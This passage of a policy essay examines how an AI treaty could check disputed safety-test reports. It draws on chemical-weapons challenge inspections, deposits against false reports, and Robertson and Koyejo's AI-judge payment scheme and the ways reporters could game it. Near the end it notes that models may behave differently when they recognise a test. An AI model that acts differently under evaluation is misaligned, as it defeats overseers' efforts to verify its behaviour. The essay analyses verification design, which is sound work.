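The Executive Council can stop the inspection if it finds the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. It has 12 hours to decide, and three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, must vote to stop. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A member that abstains or is absent in effect helps the accuser. After the inspection, the Council also reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, considers whether it should pay some of the cost.

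These rules favour allowing the inspection and punishing abuse later, which suits a danger that a host could hide within days. They are also untested. No state had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have asked for specially arranged missions instead, including some in Syria and Britain.

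The procedure has gone unused despite accusations of violations. About five years after the treaty took effect, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey noted that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations but had never requested an inspection. Washington may have feared that inspectors would find nothing, or that Iran would demand an inspection in return. An accuser who avoids the formal procedure also avoids its penalties. If an AI treaty punished only abusive formal reports, Southland could make the same accusation in a press release without penalty.

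### Deposits and rewards for the truth

A treaty could instead require Southland to pay a deposit with every formal report, and to lose it if the laboratory can't confirm the finding. In the earlier example, Southland would gain 10 if its exaggeration went unexposed and lose 30 if it was exposed, so exaggerating was worthwhile when the chance of exposure was below 25 per cent. A deposit of 60 would lower that threshold to 10 / (10 + 30 + 60), or 10 per cent.

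The deposit would also discourage honest testers. If the laboratory fails to confirm one real failure in ten, an honest report carries an expected loss of 6, so Southland would not report a real finding worth 5 to it. A deposit of 20 cuts the honest tester's expected loss to 2, but exaggeration would still be worthwhile if the chance of exposure were below 17 per cent. Losing money might not deter a government, so the treaty could instead take away days of access to the other side's models. No deposit could settle a claim about intent, because the laboratory would have nothing to confirm.

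Economists have designed payments for cases where nobody knows the right answer. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) describes a scheme in which several reporters describe the same things without seeing each other's work, and each earns more the more information their reports have in common. Changing a report without new evidence cannot add information about the thing it describes, so lying never raises the payment.

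To measure the shared information, Robertson and Koyejo ask an AI judge whether two reports describe the same source. The score is the share of matching pairs the judge gets right, plus the share of mismatched pairs it gets right, minus one. Suppose two teams each report on 20 models, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of matching pairs and 70 per cent of mismatched ones. The score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. A team that wrote "this model is a grave danger" about every model would score about 0, because the judge couldn't tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.

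When Robertson and Koyejo deliberately altered texts to fool the system, it still distinguished faithful reports from faulty ones fairly well, scoring 0.70 to 0.77 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. AI judges that rated quality directly scored 0.54 to 0.67. But AI systems wrote these reports from ordinary sources such as documents, and governments with something to gain from the verdict would behave differently.

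The scheme can fail if reporters share information that has nothing to do with the truth. Two of Southland's allies, for example, could agree to use the same stock phrases for the same models. In theory, the scheme also leaves consistent exaggeration unpunished. A team that tripled every failure rate would lose nothing, because a reader could recover the original figures by dividing by three. Repeating the test would catch the tripling, so payments like this could only supplement laboratory testing.

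### When the rules protect a guilty host

Rules that expose liars can also help a host reject true findings. Hungary's laboratory was right about all seven chemicals but got no credit under the OPCW's scoring. That is fair in an exam, but if it had reported a real nerve agent, nobody should have concluded the sample was safe. Similarly, if Southland forgot to record a seed or published two days early, Northland would try to get the whole report thrown out. The treaty should treat such a finding as unconfirmed and have the laboratory run the prompt anyway.

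The rules also force Southland to show how it attacks models and Northland to let an outsider load its weights. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the treaty, but still obliges it to make every reasonable effort to show that it has complied. Northland could use a clause like that to hide its training methods, or stretch it to hide the records that would show what caused the failure. None of the tests described here would settle a dispute about intent without those records.

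Dong concedes that even with verification, states will still argue about where to draw red lines and where the test data comes from. She adds that a single certificate would soon be worthless because models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, so she wants the checking to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. She is more optimistic about cryptography, which she says can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about the weights. That is true of small models, but the proof methods are still new, and the Google pilot depended on Google.

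She also thinks Washington uses safety standards to protect American companies and shut out competitors. Under her proposal, the American agency CAISI would have to let an independent laboratory run its private hijacking tests, and the Chinese regulator that summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip would have to produce evidence that an outside engineer could check.
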